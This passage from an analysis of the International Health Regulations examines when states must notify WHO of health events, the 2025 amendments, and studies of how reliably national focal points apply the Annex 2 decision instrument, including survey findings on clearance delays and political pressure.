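After Monday's result, the official had a suspicion but no duty to notify. Article 8 covers events that do not require notification, particularly those for which the state has too little information to complete the decision instrument. The state should keep WHO informed through its focal point and consult it on suitable health measures, and it may ask WHO to help assess the evidence. The official could have told WHO about the turmeric sample on Monday and explained that the search for the rest of the batch had begun.

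Under Article 7, the compromise that ended the dispute over deliberate releases, the decision instrument still determines whether an unexpected or unusual event may constitute a PHEIC. The threshold is therefore no lower for such events, and one that meets only that criterion falls outside the article. Article 7 may, however, add a broader duty to share information. Article 6 lists the kinds of details a state should send where possible, while Article 7 requires all relevant information without that qualification.

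A government that notifies or consults WHO also receives some protection, since WHO no longer publishes every report automatically. Under Article 11, WHO uses what it learns from notifications and consultations to verify and assess the event and to assist the state, and may not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions applies:

- the Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC
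- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods requires international control measures at once

WHO must also consult the state before it releases the information. It may then inform the public as well, if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. It does this mainly through *Disease Outbreak News*. A WHO presentation (2023) describes a clearance process that involves roughly 10 to 50 people for each item, so publication isn't automatic and takes time.

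The protection is weakest for exporting countries, which may want it most. Confidentiality gives a government time to establish the facts, but it cannot protect an exporter once other countries have to act on them. In the turmeric case, the contaminated goods were already abroad when the duty to notify arose, and the importing countries needed to take them off the shelves. WHO could have relied on the last condition to warn those countries within hours.

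The IHR rules adopted in 2005 reduce what a government can expect to gain by delaying notification, although they do not punish it for failing to notify. WHO may now use reports from other sources, such as the press or another government, and must seek verification from the state concerned if the event may constitute a PHEIC. Within 24 hours, the state must reply to or acknowledge the request and supply the information available to it. If the state declines WHO's offer to assess the event together, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.

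### What changed in September 2025

The Assembly amended the IHR on 1 June 2024 through the resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (World Health Assembly, 2024). The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and left the four criteria, the guiding questions, the two-of-four rule and both time limits unchanged. The table compares the passages on notification, based on the flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* (2008) and the marked-up amendments in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024).

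| Provision | 2005 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2, always-notifiable diseases | Polio due to wild-type poliovirus | Polio due to polioviruses of any type |
| Annex 2, any other event | Includes events of unknown cause or source | Also names clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause |
| Article 6 | WHO passes on notifications that concern the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO also passes on those that concern other intergovernmental organisations |
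| Article 8 | A state "may" consult WHO | A state "should" consult WHO, in a timely manner |
| Article 10 | WHO "may" share information if a state declines to collaborate and the risk justifies it | WHO "should" share it in those circumstances |

The change for polio concerns strains that descend from the oral vaccine. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which can circulate in places where few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. Before the amendment, officials had to assess cases from these strains against the four criteria. In most countries the cases would have met the two needed for notification, since paralysis is serious and polio is unexpected where vaccination has eliminated it. The new wording matters more where vaccine-derived outbreaks keep returning and an official could argue that another one is not unusual. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting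 of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* lists the broader duty to notify among the key amendments.

The new wording on respiratory disease describes how SARS and COVID-19 first appeared. An official must assess such clusters against the four criteria rather than notify them automatically, though an unknown agent and severe illness will usually meet two of them. The amendment mainly prevents officials from dismissing a few cases of unusual pneumonia without assessing them. The Assembly described a pattern of illness that the next unknown virus might also produce, instead of adding COVID-19 itself to either list.

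Article 8 now says "should" instead of "may", which makes the recommendation stronger but does not create an obligation. The IHR use "shall" for obligations. A government with little information about an event can therefore still withhold that information without clearly breaking a rule, as long as the event does not yet meet two of the Annex 2 criteria.

The amendments also created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert within the PHEIC category. It applies to communicable diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies. States do not apply this definition when deciding whether to notify.

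The amended text did not bind 14 of the 196 States Parties when it took effect. Eleven, including Brazil, Canada, Germany and the United States, had rejected the 2024 amendments, several of them only because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The text was due to apply a year later to the other three, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period. For polio, Canada's public guidance still lists only the wild type as always notifiable. A Canadian official with a vaccine-derived case would have to work through the four criteria, and would almost certainly notify WHO as a result.

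## Tests of the instrument on invented and past events

The two officials in the turmeric case had the same text and the same facts but reached opposite answers. A test that 196 countries apply separately is of little use if this happens often, or if officials agree but are wrong. Researchers call agreement between users "reliability" and correctness "validity".

WHO was interested in both from early on. The *Work sheet on the International Health Regulations revision proposals* told participants to write down their answers before discussing them, partly to see how consistently people could apply the prototype. In one exercise, a traveller brings home a mosquito-borne virus that has killed 30% of patients elsewhere, and then someone who has not travelled falls ill with it. The worksheet contains only the exercises; the published figures come from a 2006 workshop, a 2009 survey of national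 officials and a 2012 study of past outbreaks.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

All three sets of figures describe the instrument's accuracy in the terms used for medical screening tests. A screening test can miss a sick person or alarm a healthy one. Similarly, an official using Annex 2 can fail to notify WHO of an event that other countries needed to know about, or notify it of one that did not concern them. Three measures describe how often these errors occur. In the table, "important" events are those a state ought to notify.

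| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of important events that the test catches | Important events flagged ÷ all important events |
| Specificity | Share of unimportant events that the test leaves out | Unimportant events left out ÷ all unimportant events |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged events that are important | Important events flagged ÷ all events flagged |

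Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because an official could achieve perfect sensitivity by notifying WHO of every event and perfect specificity by notifying it of none. The positive predictive value, the chance that a notified event deserves attention, matters most to the person at WHO who receives the notification. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on how common important events are.

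Calculating any of these figures requires someone to decide which events were important. Doctors can check a pregnancy test against what happens months later, but there is no similar check on whether a country should have notified WHO of an outbreak, so the two published studies both used panels of experts.

### Ten invented events

In 2008 a group of experts advised WHO to measure how far National Focal Points agreed when they used Annex 2. WHO commissioned and paid for a survey by the infection control programme of Geneva's university hospitals, and two of the study's five authors worked at WHO. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues report in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011) that 142 of the 193 invited focal points (74%) completed the survey. Half of the respondents were doctors and a third were epidemiologists. Many had little practice with the instrument,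 since 18% had not applied it in the previous year and another 51% applied it less than once a month.

Each focal point read ten short descriptions of fictitious events. The events included a pneumonia resembling SARS that had killed health workers, drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic, HIV drugs that had stopped working, a fungal poison in wheat, a case of wild polio, and blast and burn injuries from an accident. For each event, the officials first said whether they personally thought WHO should hear of it. They then judged each of the four criteria and decided whether the IHR required notification. Seven experts recommended by WHO's six regions judged the same events. Haustein and colleagues treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven experts gave it.

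The experts decided that five of the ten events required notification and four did not, and they could not agree on the tenth. The median focal point correctly identified four of the five notifiable events, a sensitivity of 80%, but only two of the four non-notifiable events, a specificity of 50%. Between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed with the experts on each notifiable event, but only 42% to 60% did on each non-notifiable event, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

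Haustein and colleagues call agreement above 70% high, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. Agreement at that level can still leave important events unreported, because an outbreak usually begins in one country and only that country's focal point decides whether to notify WHO. For a typical notifiable event in the survey, 18% of focal points did not choose to notify. If officials responded the same way to real events, roughly one important event in five or six would go unreported because of how the focal point read the instrument, even with all the facts available and no minister objecting.

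These percentages are based on very few events, so one more correct answer raises a focal point's sensitivity by 20 percentage points or its specificity by 25. The large number of respondents does not solve this problem, because a different set of ten stories might have produced quite different scores.

The survey also found that the experts always followed the two-of-four rule, while 64% of focal points departed from it at least once. These departures occurred in 15% of the focal points' assessments overall. Excluding the polio case, the focal points found at least two criteria met in 71% of assessments but decided to notify in 66%. If every departure had been a decision not to notify, the gap would have been about 15 points instead of five, so some focal points must have chosen to notify WHO of events that met fewer than two criteria by their own answers.

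If the officials had followed the rule strictly, their median specificity, measured against the experts' judgments, would have dropped from two events in four to one in four, with no significant gain in sensitivity. Apparently many officials answered yes to the criteria more readily than the experts did, then overrode the result when it seemed excessive. This may be sensible, but it breaks a binding rule, and it means the written criteria only partly explain officials' decisions.

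The instrument still had a small effect of its own. The officials would have notified WHO in 62% of assessments if they had gone by personal opinion alone, four percentage points less than when they applied the IHR.

On the nine events where the experts had a clear view, the average focal point agreed with them 6.2 times, while random guessing between yes and no would average 4.5. A country's income and how often its officials used Annex 2 were associated with the score, but together they accounted for only 15% of the variation among focal points. More practice might therefore help, though probably not by much.

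On nine of the 36 judgements about individual criteria, fewer than five of the seven experts agreed. Four of the seven, including Preben Aavitsland, had also belonged to the group that rewrote Annex 2 in February 2005, so the experts' answers are good evidence of what the drafters meant. The survey therefore shows fairly well whether officials understand the instrument as its designers did, but less well whether the instrument picks out the events that other countries need to know about.

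### Where the officials disagreed

Officials mostly agreed when common sense was enough. Hardly anyone disputed that arsenic in drinking water is serious, or that a pneumonia that kills health workers is serious and unusual. Officials disagreed about matters that Annex 2 leaves open.

One scenario described a moderate rise in cases of dengue, a mosquito-borne fever. The officials disagreed about whether this was serious, because that depends on how large an increase must be to count as serious. Haustein and colleagues think that only numerical thresholds, which Annex 2 does not contain, would produce complete agreement.

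Another scenario involved a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients, that resisted every antibiotic. Most officials thought it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected. Such resistance was unusual at the time, but doctors had been warning for years that resistance was increasing, so in that sense it was expected. The experts were divided on this criterion too, although at least five concluded that the event did not require notification. The example shows a weakness in the criterion, because a danger that grows slowly can become ordinary, and therefore harder to notify, without becoming less dangerous.

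Foot-and-mouth disease was the event on which the experts did not agree. It affects cattle and other animals and rarely infects people, yet 78% of focal points would have notified WHO. An official who starts with the four questions can easily answer yes to two of them, because the disease crosses borders and other countries respond by banning meat and livestock. But Article 1 defines an event as requiring a threat to human health, and an official who starts there may never reach the questions. If this narrower reading is right, the 78% would have notified WHO unnecessarily. Haustein and colleagues suggest that Annex 2 may not be clear enough about animal diseases.

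More surprisingly, the officials also disagreed about the accident with blast and burn injuries. They largely agreed that it carried no risk of international spread or restrictions, so the rule could require notification only if the accident was both serious and unusual. The experts decided that it did not require notification, but the focal points were split almost evenly.

Officials disagreed most often about whether an event posed a significant risk of international spread. On ten of the 36 judgements about individual criteria, fewer than 60% of officials gave the most common answer, and five of these ten concerned spread. Some officials seem to have asked whether the agent could spread between countries, as a virus like SARS can, and others whether there was any sign that it was about to. The examples in Annex 2 support the second, narrower reading, because most of them describe circumstances,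 such as a patient who has recently travelled abroad or attended an international gathering. A new pneumonia in a town that no patient has left would meet the criterion on the broader reading but not on the narrower one.

In the pneumonia scenario this did not change the outcome, because the event already met two other criteria. Under the two-of-four rule, disagreement about one criterion often has no effect for this reason. But when exactly one other criterion is met, as most officials thought in the *Klebsiella* case, the disputed criterion determines the outcome.

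Opinions also varied on the risk that the pneumonia, the failing HIV drugs and the contaminated wheat would lead to travel or trade restrictions. Haustein and colleagues attribute this partly to political considerations. They recommend that WHO define terms such as "significant risk of international spread" more clearly and provide more worked examples.

### 175 past events

Researchers can also test the instrument on real outbreaks, whose outcomes are known. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) took events from an existing catalogue of 335 emerging diseases between 1940 and 2004, working backwards from the most recent. After removing duplicates and events with too little information, they had 175. Of these, 70 involved a new pathogen, 54 involved drug resistance, 44 were increases in a known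 disease and 7 were new forms of illness.

One investigator applied the four criteria to each event, using only what was known at the time, and counted it as notifiable if it met at least two. Three experts, working separately and without knowing the investigator's decisions, then judged how each event had turned out. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the event was serious, that it was unusual or unexpected, that it spread internationally and that it led to restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues added up the scores for each statement and counted an event as important if at least two of the four totals were positive.

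| | Important | Not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the investigator | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

Sensitivity was 44 out of 46, or about 96%, and specificity was 49 out of 129, or 38%. The statistical margins were 90% to 100% for sensitivity and 30% to 46% for specificity. The positive predictive value was 44 out of 124, or about 35%, so nearly two out of three flagged events did not matter internationally.

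The table also suggests that the instrument is useful mainly for ruling events out, and much less useful for identifying the important ones among those it flags. Of all the events, 26% were important. The share was 35% among flagged events and 4% among unflagged events (two of 51).

Edelstein and colleagues also compared the investigator's answers with the experts' on each criterion.

| Criterion | Investigator's question, at the time | Experts' question, afterwards | Agreement |
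|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Is the impact serious? | Was the impact serious? | 49.7% |
| Unusualness | Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Was it unusual or unexpected? | 58.3% |
| Spread | Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Did it spread internationally? | 81.1% |
| Restrictions | Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Did it lead to restrictions? | 96% |

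Agreement on seriousness was no better than if both sides had flipped coins. Seriousness and unusualness are matters of degree, unlike whether an outbreak crossed a border. Edelstein and colleagues conclude that reducing false alarms should start with tightening these two criteria. The 96% agreement on restrictions calls for some caution, because agreement is easy when an outcome is rare. If only one event in 25 had led to restrictions, an investigator who answered no every time would also have scored 96%.

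Judging events in hindsight probably makes the specificity look worse than it was. If an outbreak could easily have spread but doctors contained it, notifying WHO would have been right, yet the notification can count as a false alarm in the study. Hindsight explains only part of the result, because the investigator and the experts agreed fairly often about spread. Most of their disagreement concerned seriousness and unusualness, where both sides answered nearly the same question.

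The experts' verdict also used the instrument's four criteria and its two-of-four threshold. The study therefore tests whether an early reading of the criteria predicts a later one, but it cannot show whether they were the right four to choose. Johan Giesecke, a co-author of the study, had sat on the 2005 expert group, so a designer of Annex 2 was again involved. The three panel members also sometimes disagreed, and their individual verdicts matched the joint one for 77%, 85% and 86% of events.

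The choice of events also limits the results. All were emerging infections, so the study does not cover chemical leaks, contaminated food or ordinary outbreaks of long-known diseases, which the all-hazards duty includes. There were 77 events from the Americas and only eight from Africa, largely because richer countries detect and publish more. The investigator could also recognise famous cases, such as the first outbreak of Nipah virus, and may have been more likely to flag them.

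Even so, the two studies are consistent with each other. The single investigator applied the rule mechanically and got high sensitivity and low specificity, while the focal points in the survey used their discretion and got lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Edelstein and colleagues also report that a 2006 workshop tested the instrument on ten events and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%. That study is unpublished, and WHO's later mention of it does not describe the methods, so it deserves little weight. But it also suggests that the instrument misses few notifiable events while flagging too many others.

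### When important events are rare

In Edelstein and colleagues' sample, 26% of events were important. The catalogue they used contained diseases that scientists had thought worth writing about, but a health ministry also receives reports of minor events, such as stomach bugs in schools and illness from bad oysters. The share of important events in its daily reports is surely much lower, which reduces the instrument's positive predictive value.

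If *p* is the share of events that are important, the positive predictive value is:

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose officials assess 1,000 events with the instrument and 10% are important. The instrument catches about 96 of the 100 important events, but it also wrongly flags 62% of the other 900, or 558. WHO then receives about 654 notifications, of which 96, or 15%, are for important events. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of important events, using the study's sensitivity and specificity.

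| Share of events that are important | Important events flagged, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | False alarms for each important event flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 252 | 457 | 35% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 96 | 558 | 15% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 614 | 1.5% | 64 |

A better test would not entirely solve the problem. If only one event in 100 is important, fewer than 9% of the events flagged by a test with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 90% would be important. Any open-ended search for rare dangers produces mostly false alarms unless its specificity is extremely high.

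The last row is probably too pessimistic about Annex 2. The calculation keeps specificity at 38% throughout, but officials can dismiss bad oysters more easily than an unfamiliar bacterium. Also, as Edelstein and colleagues point out, focal points would discard the least worrying events before applying the criteria, so important events would make up a larger share of those they assess than of the raw reports.

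Neither study measured how many important events this first sorting discards. If officials discard one important event in five before they open Annex 2, an instrument with a sensitivity of 96% catches only 77% of all important events. The sorting depends entirely on judgement and may leave no record.

### Whether over-reporting matters

Both studies argue that low specificity is acceptable for now because missing a dangerous outbreak can be disastrous, while a false alarm takes some WHO staff time, and WHO receives few notifications. In the first year and a half, WHO could specifically identify only 14 reports from focal points as notifications, according to its *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2009). Even if nine of those were false alarms, WHO could easily have checked all 14.

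The argument is sound with respect to WHO's workload. Even with 64 false alarms for each important event, notification is worthwhile if missing the event would do more than 64 times the harm of a false alarm. Checking several dozen harmless outbreaks to learn of the next epidemic like SARS early would be a small burden compared with the harm SARS did.

But notifying WHO of a harmless outbreak can also hurt the notifying country, through trade bans like those that Peru and India suffered. Because the benefit of notifying goes mostly to other countries, a government concerned about its own exports may well find 64 false alarms, or even two, too many.

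The argument also depends on states rarely using the instrument. If every focal point began to apply Annex 2 as the IHR require, notifications would increase, and most of the extra ones would probably be false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues accept this. They consider the instrument adequate while notifications are few, but expect that WHO would need more specific criteria if the number rose.

More specific criteria could make the instrument worse at its main task. A threshold would settle arguments about dengue, but nobody can set one for a disease that does not exist yet. Both studies value the loose wording for this reason, and Edelstein and colleagues want sensitivity to remain the priority in any revision. As a reasonable compromise, Haustein and colleagues suggest writing more specific criteria for *common* events. Officials would then argue less about familiar cases and could still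 use the open questions for unfamiliar ones.

### How a disease list would have done

Neither study compared its events against a disease list, but their data allow a rough estimate. None of the five invented events that the experts considered notifiable was cholera, plague or yellow fever, so IHR 1969 would have missed all five. It would also have raised no false alarms over the dengue, the *Klebsiella* or the accident. The short list of always-notifiable diseases in IHR 2005 would have covered the polio case, and the pneumonia if it had turned out to be SARS.

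Of the 46 important past events, 19 involved a new pathogen. Even a list of every known disease would have missed those 19 when they first appeared, so its sensitivity could not have exceeded 59%, compared with 96% for the four criteria. This comparison overstates the instrument's usual advantage, because the catalogue consisted of emerging diseases, and new pathogens make up a smaller share of the events that a ministry normally sees. It still supports the negotiators' main reason for giving up the list.

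The survey also casts some doubt on the main advantage of a list, that everyone should apply it in the same way. No event in the survey led more than 91% of focal points to choose notification, so at least 9% did not choose to notify WHO even of the polio case. This suggests that officials also need to know the rules, however clear the rules are, though the survey may have misled some of them by making everyone answer the four questions for polio too.

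### Pressure on officials

Respondents in both studies could choose to notify without risking their country's exports. Haustein and colleagues told focal points to use only the information in each scenario and kept their answers anonymous. In a real event, a focal point may lack much of the information, and the decision may belong to a minister or another agency. Some respondents may also have thought that an unnecessary notification would look better than a missed one, which would raise the measured sensitivity.

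Haustein and colleagues infer from the officials' good sensitivity that a fault in Annex 2 is unlikely to explain why focal points report so little to WHO. They think weak surveillance, poor communication between offices, or political and economic worries within countries are more likely causes. WHO's web page on the evaluations, *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, repeats this conclusion.

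The survey partly supports this conclusion. It shows that most officials recognise a notifiable event when they have a clear description of it, so confusion over the wording cannot explain most failures to notify. It does not measure the other causes, for which Haustein and colleagues rely on earlier research. The wording and the politics may also be harder to separate than the conclusion implies. Nearly two-thirds of focal points departed from the two-of-four rule when nothing was at stake. A government that wants to conceal an outbreak can use the same room for interpretation and say afterwards that it did not consider the event serious or unusual. At about the same time, other researchers asked officials what they thought of the instrument.

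### Later research

According to WHO's web page, the first evaluation took place in 2009 and 2010. The study of past events followed in 2012. No later study appears to have measured the instrument's sensitivity and specificity again, although experts proposed a schedule in 2005 under which at least four more would have been due by now.

More recent work focuses on how countries use the instrument. *Public Health Events’ Assessment per Annex-2 Decision-Instrument of the IHR (2005)* (Hassan, Ka Yeung and colleagues, 2023) covers the assessment of events in WHO's European region and how WHO shares information about them with governments. Such records are valuable, but sensitivity cannot be calculated from them alone because they omit unreported events.

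Other researchers take the criteria as given. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. It measures them against a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to begin an effective response. The countries used Annex 2 to choose the outbreaks. They included events that were not formally notifiable to WHO but met one of the guiding questions on seriousness, the criterion on which Edelstein and colleagues had found the least agreement.

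## What national officials say about using the instrument

University of Ottawa researchers questioned National Focal Points about the Annex 2 decision instrument between October 2009 and February 2010. Almost all (95%) said it was always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify WHO. When making such decisions, 47% said they always used it and another 30% said they usually did. They also described obstacles outside the text of Annex 2. Many could not get information about chemical or radiological events, and many needed other people's approval before notifying WHO of anything.

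WHO commissioned *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) as part of the first evaluation of Annex 2. The researchers first interviewed 29 focal points by telephone, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. They then sent an online questionnaire to all 193 focal points, and 133 (69%) completed it.

In the interviews, some officials said they applied the four criteria to every event in their national surveillance system, while others used the instrument only for events they already suspected would qualify. An official in the second group could truthfully answer "always" even if they had used the instrument only twice in a year. This may be why most focal points in Haustein and colleagues' survey, from about the same time, applied it less than once a month.

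The favourable figures also come from the officials most likely to support the instrument. Focal points exist because of the IHR, and Anema and colleagues acknowledge that focal points are probably among the best-informed supporters of the regulations in any government. The study was done for WHO, and two of its five authors were WHO staff. Focal points were also rating themselves, and 88% rated their own knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent. Only 30% said the same of awareness across their national government, and 10% of awareness in local government. Participation also varied by region, as 80% of focal points in the Americas returned questionnaires but only 43% in the Eastern Mediterranean did.

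Even people familiar with the instrument can misread it. Anema and colleagues, for example, mistake cholera, plague and yellow fever for diseases that must always be notified.

A second survey for WHO, in October and November 2019, had similar results. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports 121 replies, 16 of them incomplete, from 196 focal points. It found that 76% had based their decisions to notify mostly or completely on the Annex 2 criteria. The paper presents this as a share of officials who had notified WHO before, but it fits the paper's other figures only as a share of all respondents. If so, nearly nine in ten of the officials who had notified before relied mostly or completely on the criteria.

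Simulations provide a rough check on these self-assessments. WHO's Western Pacific office runs an annual exercise in which focal points respond to an invented event. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that only 5 of 18 participants notified WHO in 2011. From 2015 to 2023 the share was between 78% and 100%, but in 2024, when the event was an outbreak of the insect-borne Oropouche virus, it fell to 57% (20 of 35). The paper does not explain the fall. Participants knew they were in an exercise and had no exports at risk, so the results are weak evidence of how they would act under political pressure.

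### Events outside the health ministry

The all-hazards duty covers accidents at factories and power stations, but most focal points work in health ministries and depend on other agencies to tell them about such events. In the first survey, 95% had access to information about new influenza subtypes, 39% about chemical contamination and 29% about radiological spills. Almost all received surveillance data from health agencies, but only 34% received any from environment agencies and 6% from energy agencies.

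These figures may understate access somewhat. Only 45% of focal points reported access to information about smallpox, which has been eradicated, so some may have answered no because there was no information to access. The same could be true of radiological spills in countries without a nuclear industry.

Anema and colleagues also asked for which events Annex 2 was "fully relevant".

| Type of event | Had access to information | Found Annex 2 fully relevant |
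|---|---|---|
| New influenza subtype | 95% | 84% |
| SARS | 59% | 84% |
| Smallpox | 45% | 88% |
| Contaminated food | 70% | 41% |
| Contaminated water | 57% | 41% |
| Chemical contamination | 39% | 45% |
| Infectious disease among animals | 61% | 27% |

Far more officials had information about contaminated food than about smallpox, but fewer than half as many considered Annex 2 fully relevant to contaminated food as to smallpox, so lack of information does not explain the low ratings for relevance. Some interviewees said they had difficulty applying the criteria to contaminated food or a chemical spill because there is no accepted ranking of microbes and poisons by danger. Several also said the instrument was too centred on humans to be much use for animal diseases, though that complaint is partly about the scope of the IHR themselves.

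Nearly ten years later, some officials still felt that WHO's guidance treated chemical, radiation and nuclear events as secondary to infectious disease. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports this view from 25 interviews, which it combines with the 2019 survey. Kumanan Wilson and Sam Halabi discussed the findings on *Make Me Smarter on IHR*, WHO's podcast for focal points. Halabi said that officials praised WHO's training but wanted it to reach ministries of finance and the environment as well.

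The Western Pacific exercise of 2023 suggests that communicating with other agencies is harder for officials than recognising a notifiable event. The scenario was a radiological event, and 30 of the 33 participants notified WHO. Only 17 contacted another agency or sector, and only 14 sent WHO information to share with other countries' focal points. Most of these officials could evidently recognise a notifiable radiological event once they knew about it, but in a real accident another agency would usually have to tell them first.

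### Waiting for approval

In the first survey, 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. Although 89% considered the 24-hour limit reasonable, most interviewees expected delays because senior officials had to approve the notification. In 2019, more than 35% needed clearance from officials in other ministries or agencies, and 41% said a lack of authority affected how promptly they notified. The two surveys asked about clearance differently, so they do not show whether the problem had eased.

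Approval takes time partly because the officials who give it have other concerns. Wilson and colleagues describe some ministries checking the documents for accuracy and others assessing how a notification might harm the country. Many of these officials do not know the IHR. Under Annex 2, a significant risk of trade restrictions counts towards notifying WHO, but a trade ministry asked to approve the notification is likely to see that risk as a reason to wait.

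In the 2019 survey, 69% of focal points said they usually took 24 to 48 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. The IHR allow 24 hours from the assessment. By their own account, then, more than a quarter of focal points usually took at least twice the permitted time, unless some were counting from the first report of the event.

Maxwell Hardiman, a WHO official and co-author of the first survey, described the same problem in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012). He wrote that focal points knew how to assess events but mainly supplied official information on those WHO had already heard about informally. He attributed this partly to their lack of authority, which meant they had to wait for clearance.

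The IHR do not settle who within a government should decide whether to notify WHO. The duty to notify falls on the state, and the focal point's task under Article 4 is to send the notification. WHO's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (2023) describes widespread confusion between focal points and the "competent authority", the part of government responsible for carrying out health measures. On WHO's podcast, Wilson argued that the focal point, or the institution that houses it, should make these decisions because many other officials have never heard of the IHR. Halabi replied that WHO could not hold a focal point to account for a government's duties, and wanted those duties tied more firmly to politically responsible officials. Halabi also said that focal points that bring several parts of government together, as in El Salvador and the United States, could reduce delays.

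The amendments that took effect in September 2025 require each state to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the regulations across its government. Resolve to Save Lives' *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities* (2025), a briefing from a public health organisation, attributes the change partly to focal points' lack of authority to report events. The new authority may be the focal point or a separate body with better access to ministers. But the amendment does not let a focal point notify WHO without clearance, and a separate authority might either speed up approval or add another step to it.

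### What officials fear

Anema and colleagues asked focal points what worried them about contacting WHO or neighbouring countries early, before they had established the facts.

| Concern about early communication | With WHO | With neighbouring focal points |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary media attention | 28% | 25% |
| Unnecessary alarm in their own government | 25% | 15% |
| Unnecessary alarm in WHO | 23% | 11% |
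| Unnecessary travel or trade restrictions | 18% | 22% |
| Unnecessary alarm in a neighbouring government | 16% | 31% |
| None of the concerns listed | 42% | 45% |

Only 18% of officials worried about trade and travel restrictions, which is low given what happened to Peru and India. They may trust WHO's promise of confidentiality, or they may leave trade to the ministries that approve the notification. More officials worried about alarming their own government than about restrictions.

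In 2019, Packer and colleagues listed 11 factors and asked how much each affected timely notification. Concern about how WHO would use the information and uncertainty about how to report an event tied for first at 53%. Confidentiality followed at 45%, political challenges at 41%, damage to the country's image at 40%, and damage to tourism or trade at 33%. These percentages are higher than those in the 2010 survey, but that survey asked about worries over early contact rather than effects on notification, so the difference is not evidence that fear had grown.

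In 2019, only 5% of focal points said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential PHEIC. One gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. Another said the outbreak was local, with no risk of international spread. Under the two-of-four rule, however, an event can be notifiable without that risk.

Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because officials have little reason to admit a deliberate breach to researchers working for WHO. A focal point might also not see a minister's refusal as its own decision. Halabi distinguishes governments that are unable to report from those that are unwilling, and recalls a focal point's remark that all public health emergencies are political. Money and training can help governments that are unable to report. For unwilling ones, Halabi suggests an international commitment to protect countries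 from the financial losses that follow candid reporting, but doubts that governments would agree to one. In Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*, the chair of the committee that reviewed the IHR after COVID-19 also wanted to examine why some countries were reluctant to report early and whether incentives might help.

### Whether vague criteria reduce reporting

Focal points told Anema and colleagues that they knew the instrument well and used it regularly, yet a study of WHO's databases had found few notifications. The researchers noticed this discrepancy and suggest that the wording of Annex 2 may be partly responsible. The drafters left the criteria unspecific so that states would report more kinds of event, and observers expected this to produce too many notifications. But unspecific criteria also let a cautious government report less. Annex 2 does not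 specify how many cases make an outbreak serious, so an official who would rather not notify can nearly always argue that there are too few.

Anema and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. In the survey with invented events, focal points tended to notify too much, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Vague criteria evidently do not make officials reluctant to notify when notifying has no consequences for them.

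The argument is more convincing for a government that already has a motive not to notify. Suppose a focal point believes an outbreak is serious and a trade official disagrees. The focal point has no numerical threshold to cite, so the trade official can block the notification without openly rejecting the IHR. But precise wording would not remove the motive, as reports that countries hid cholera under IHR 1969 suggest.

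### Thresholds or more examples

Officials wanted more precise guidance. In the first survey, the most popular request was for more worked scenarios, at 68%. Half of the officials said that case-number thresholds for each disease would make the instrument easier to use, and 47% wanted help interpreting surveillance data in their own country's circumstances.

However, thresholds cannot cover unknown diseases, which the test was meant to catch. Officials with a table of thresholds might also come to assume they need not report events missing from it, which would bring back the main defect of the old disease list.

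Anema and colleagues call the need to interpret events in context one of the great strengths of Annex 2 but, much like Haustein and colleagues, also recommend that WHO develop thresholds of seriousness and risk of spread for specific events. The two positions are compatible if a threshold can require a "yes" answer but never a "no". A dengue outbreak above a set size would automatically count as serious, while a smaller one would still be assessed using the open questions. This would probably lead to more notifications of little importance.

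Worked scenarios are less likely to narrow the test. All the focal points interviewed found the scenarios in WHO's interim guidance helpful. Anema and colleagues expect that more scenarios would also help focal points in disputes within their governments, because a superior would find it harder to refuse a notification if WHO had published a similar case that required one. A scenario can be useful even if it involves a different disease. For example, an official facing an unknown poison could compare it with an earlier contamination that had the same pattern of illness and exports. The comparison is less reliable for more unusual events, and a reluctant ministry can always cite the differences as a reason not to notify.

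## What the notification records show

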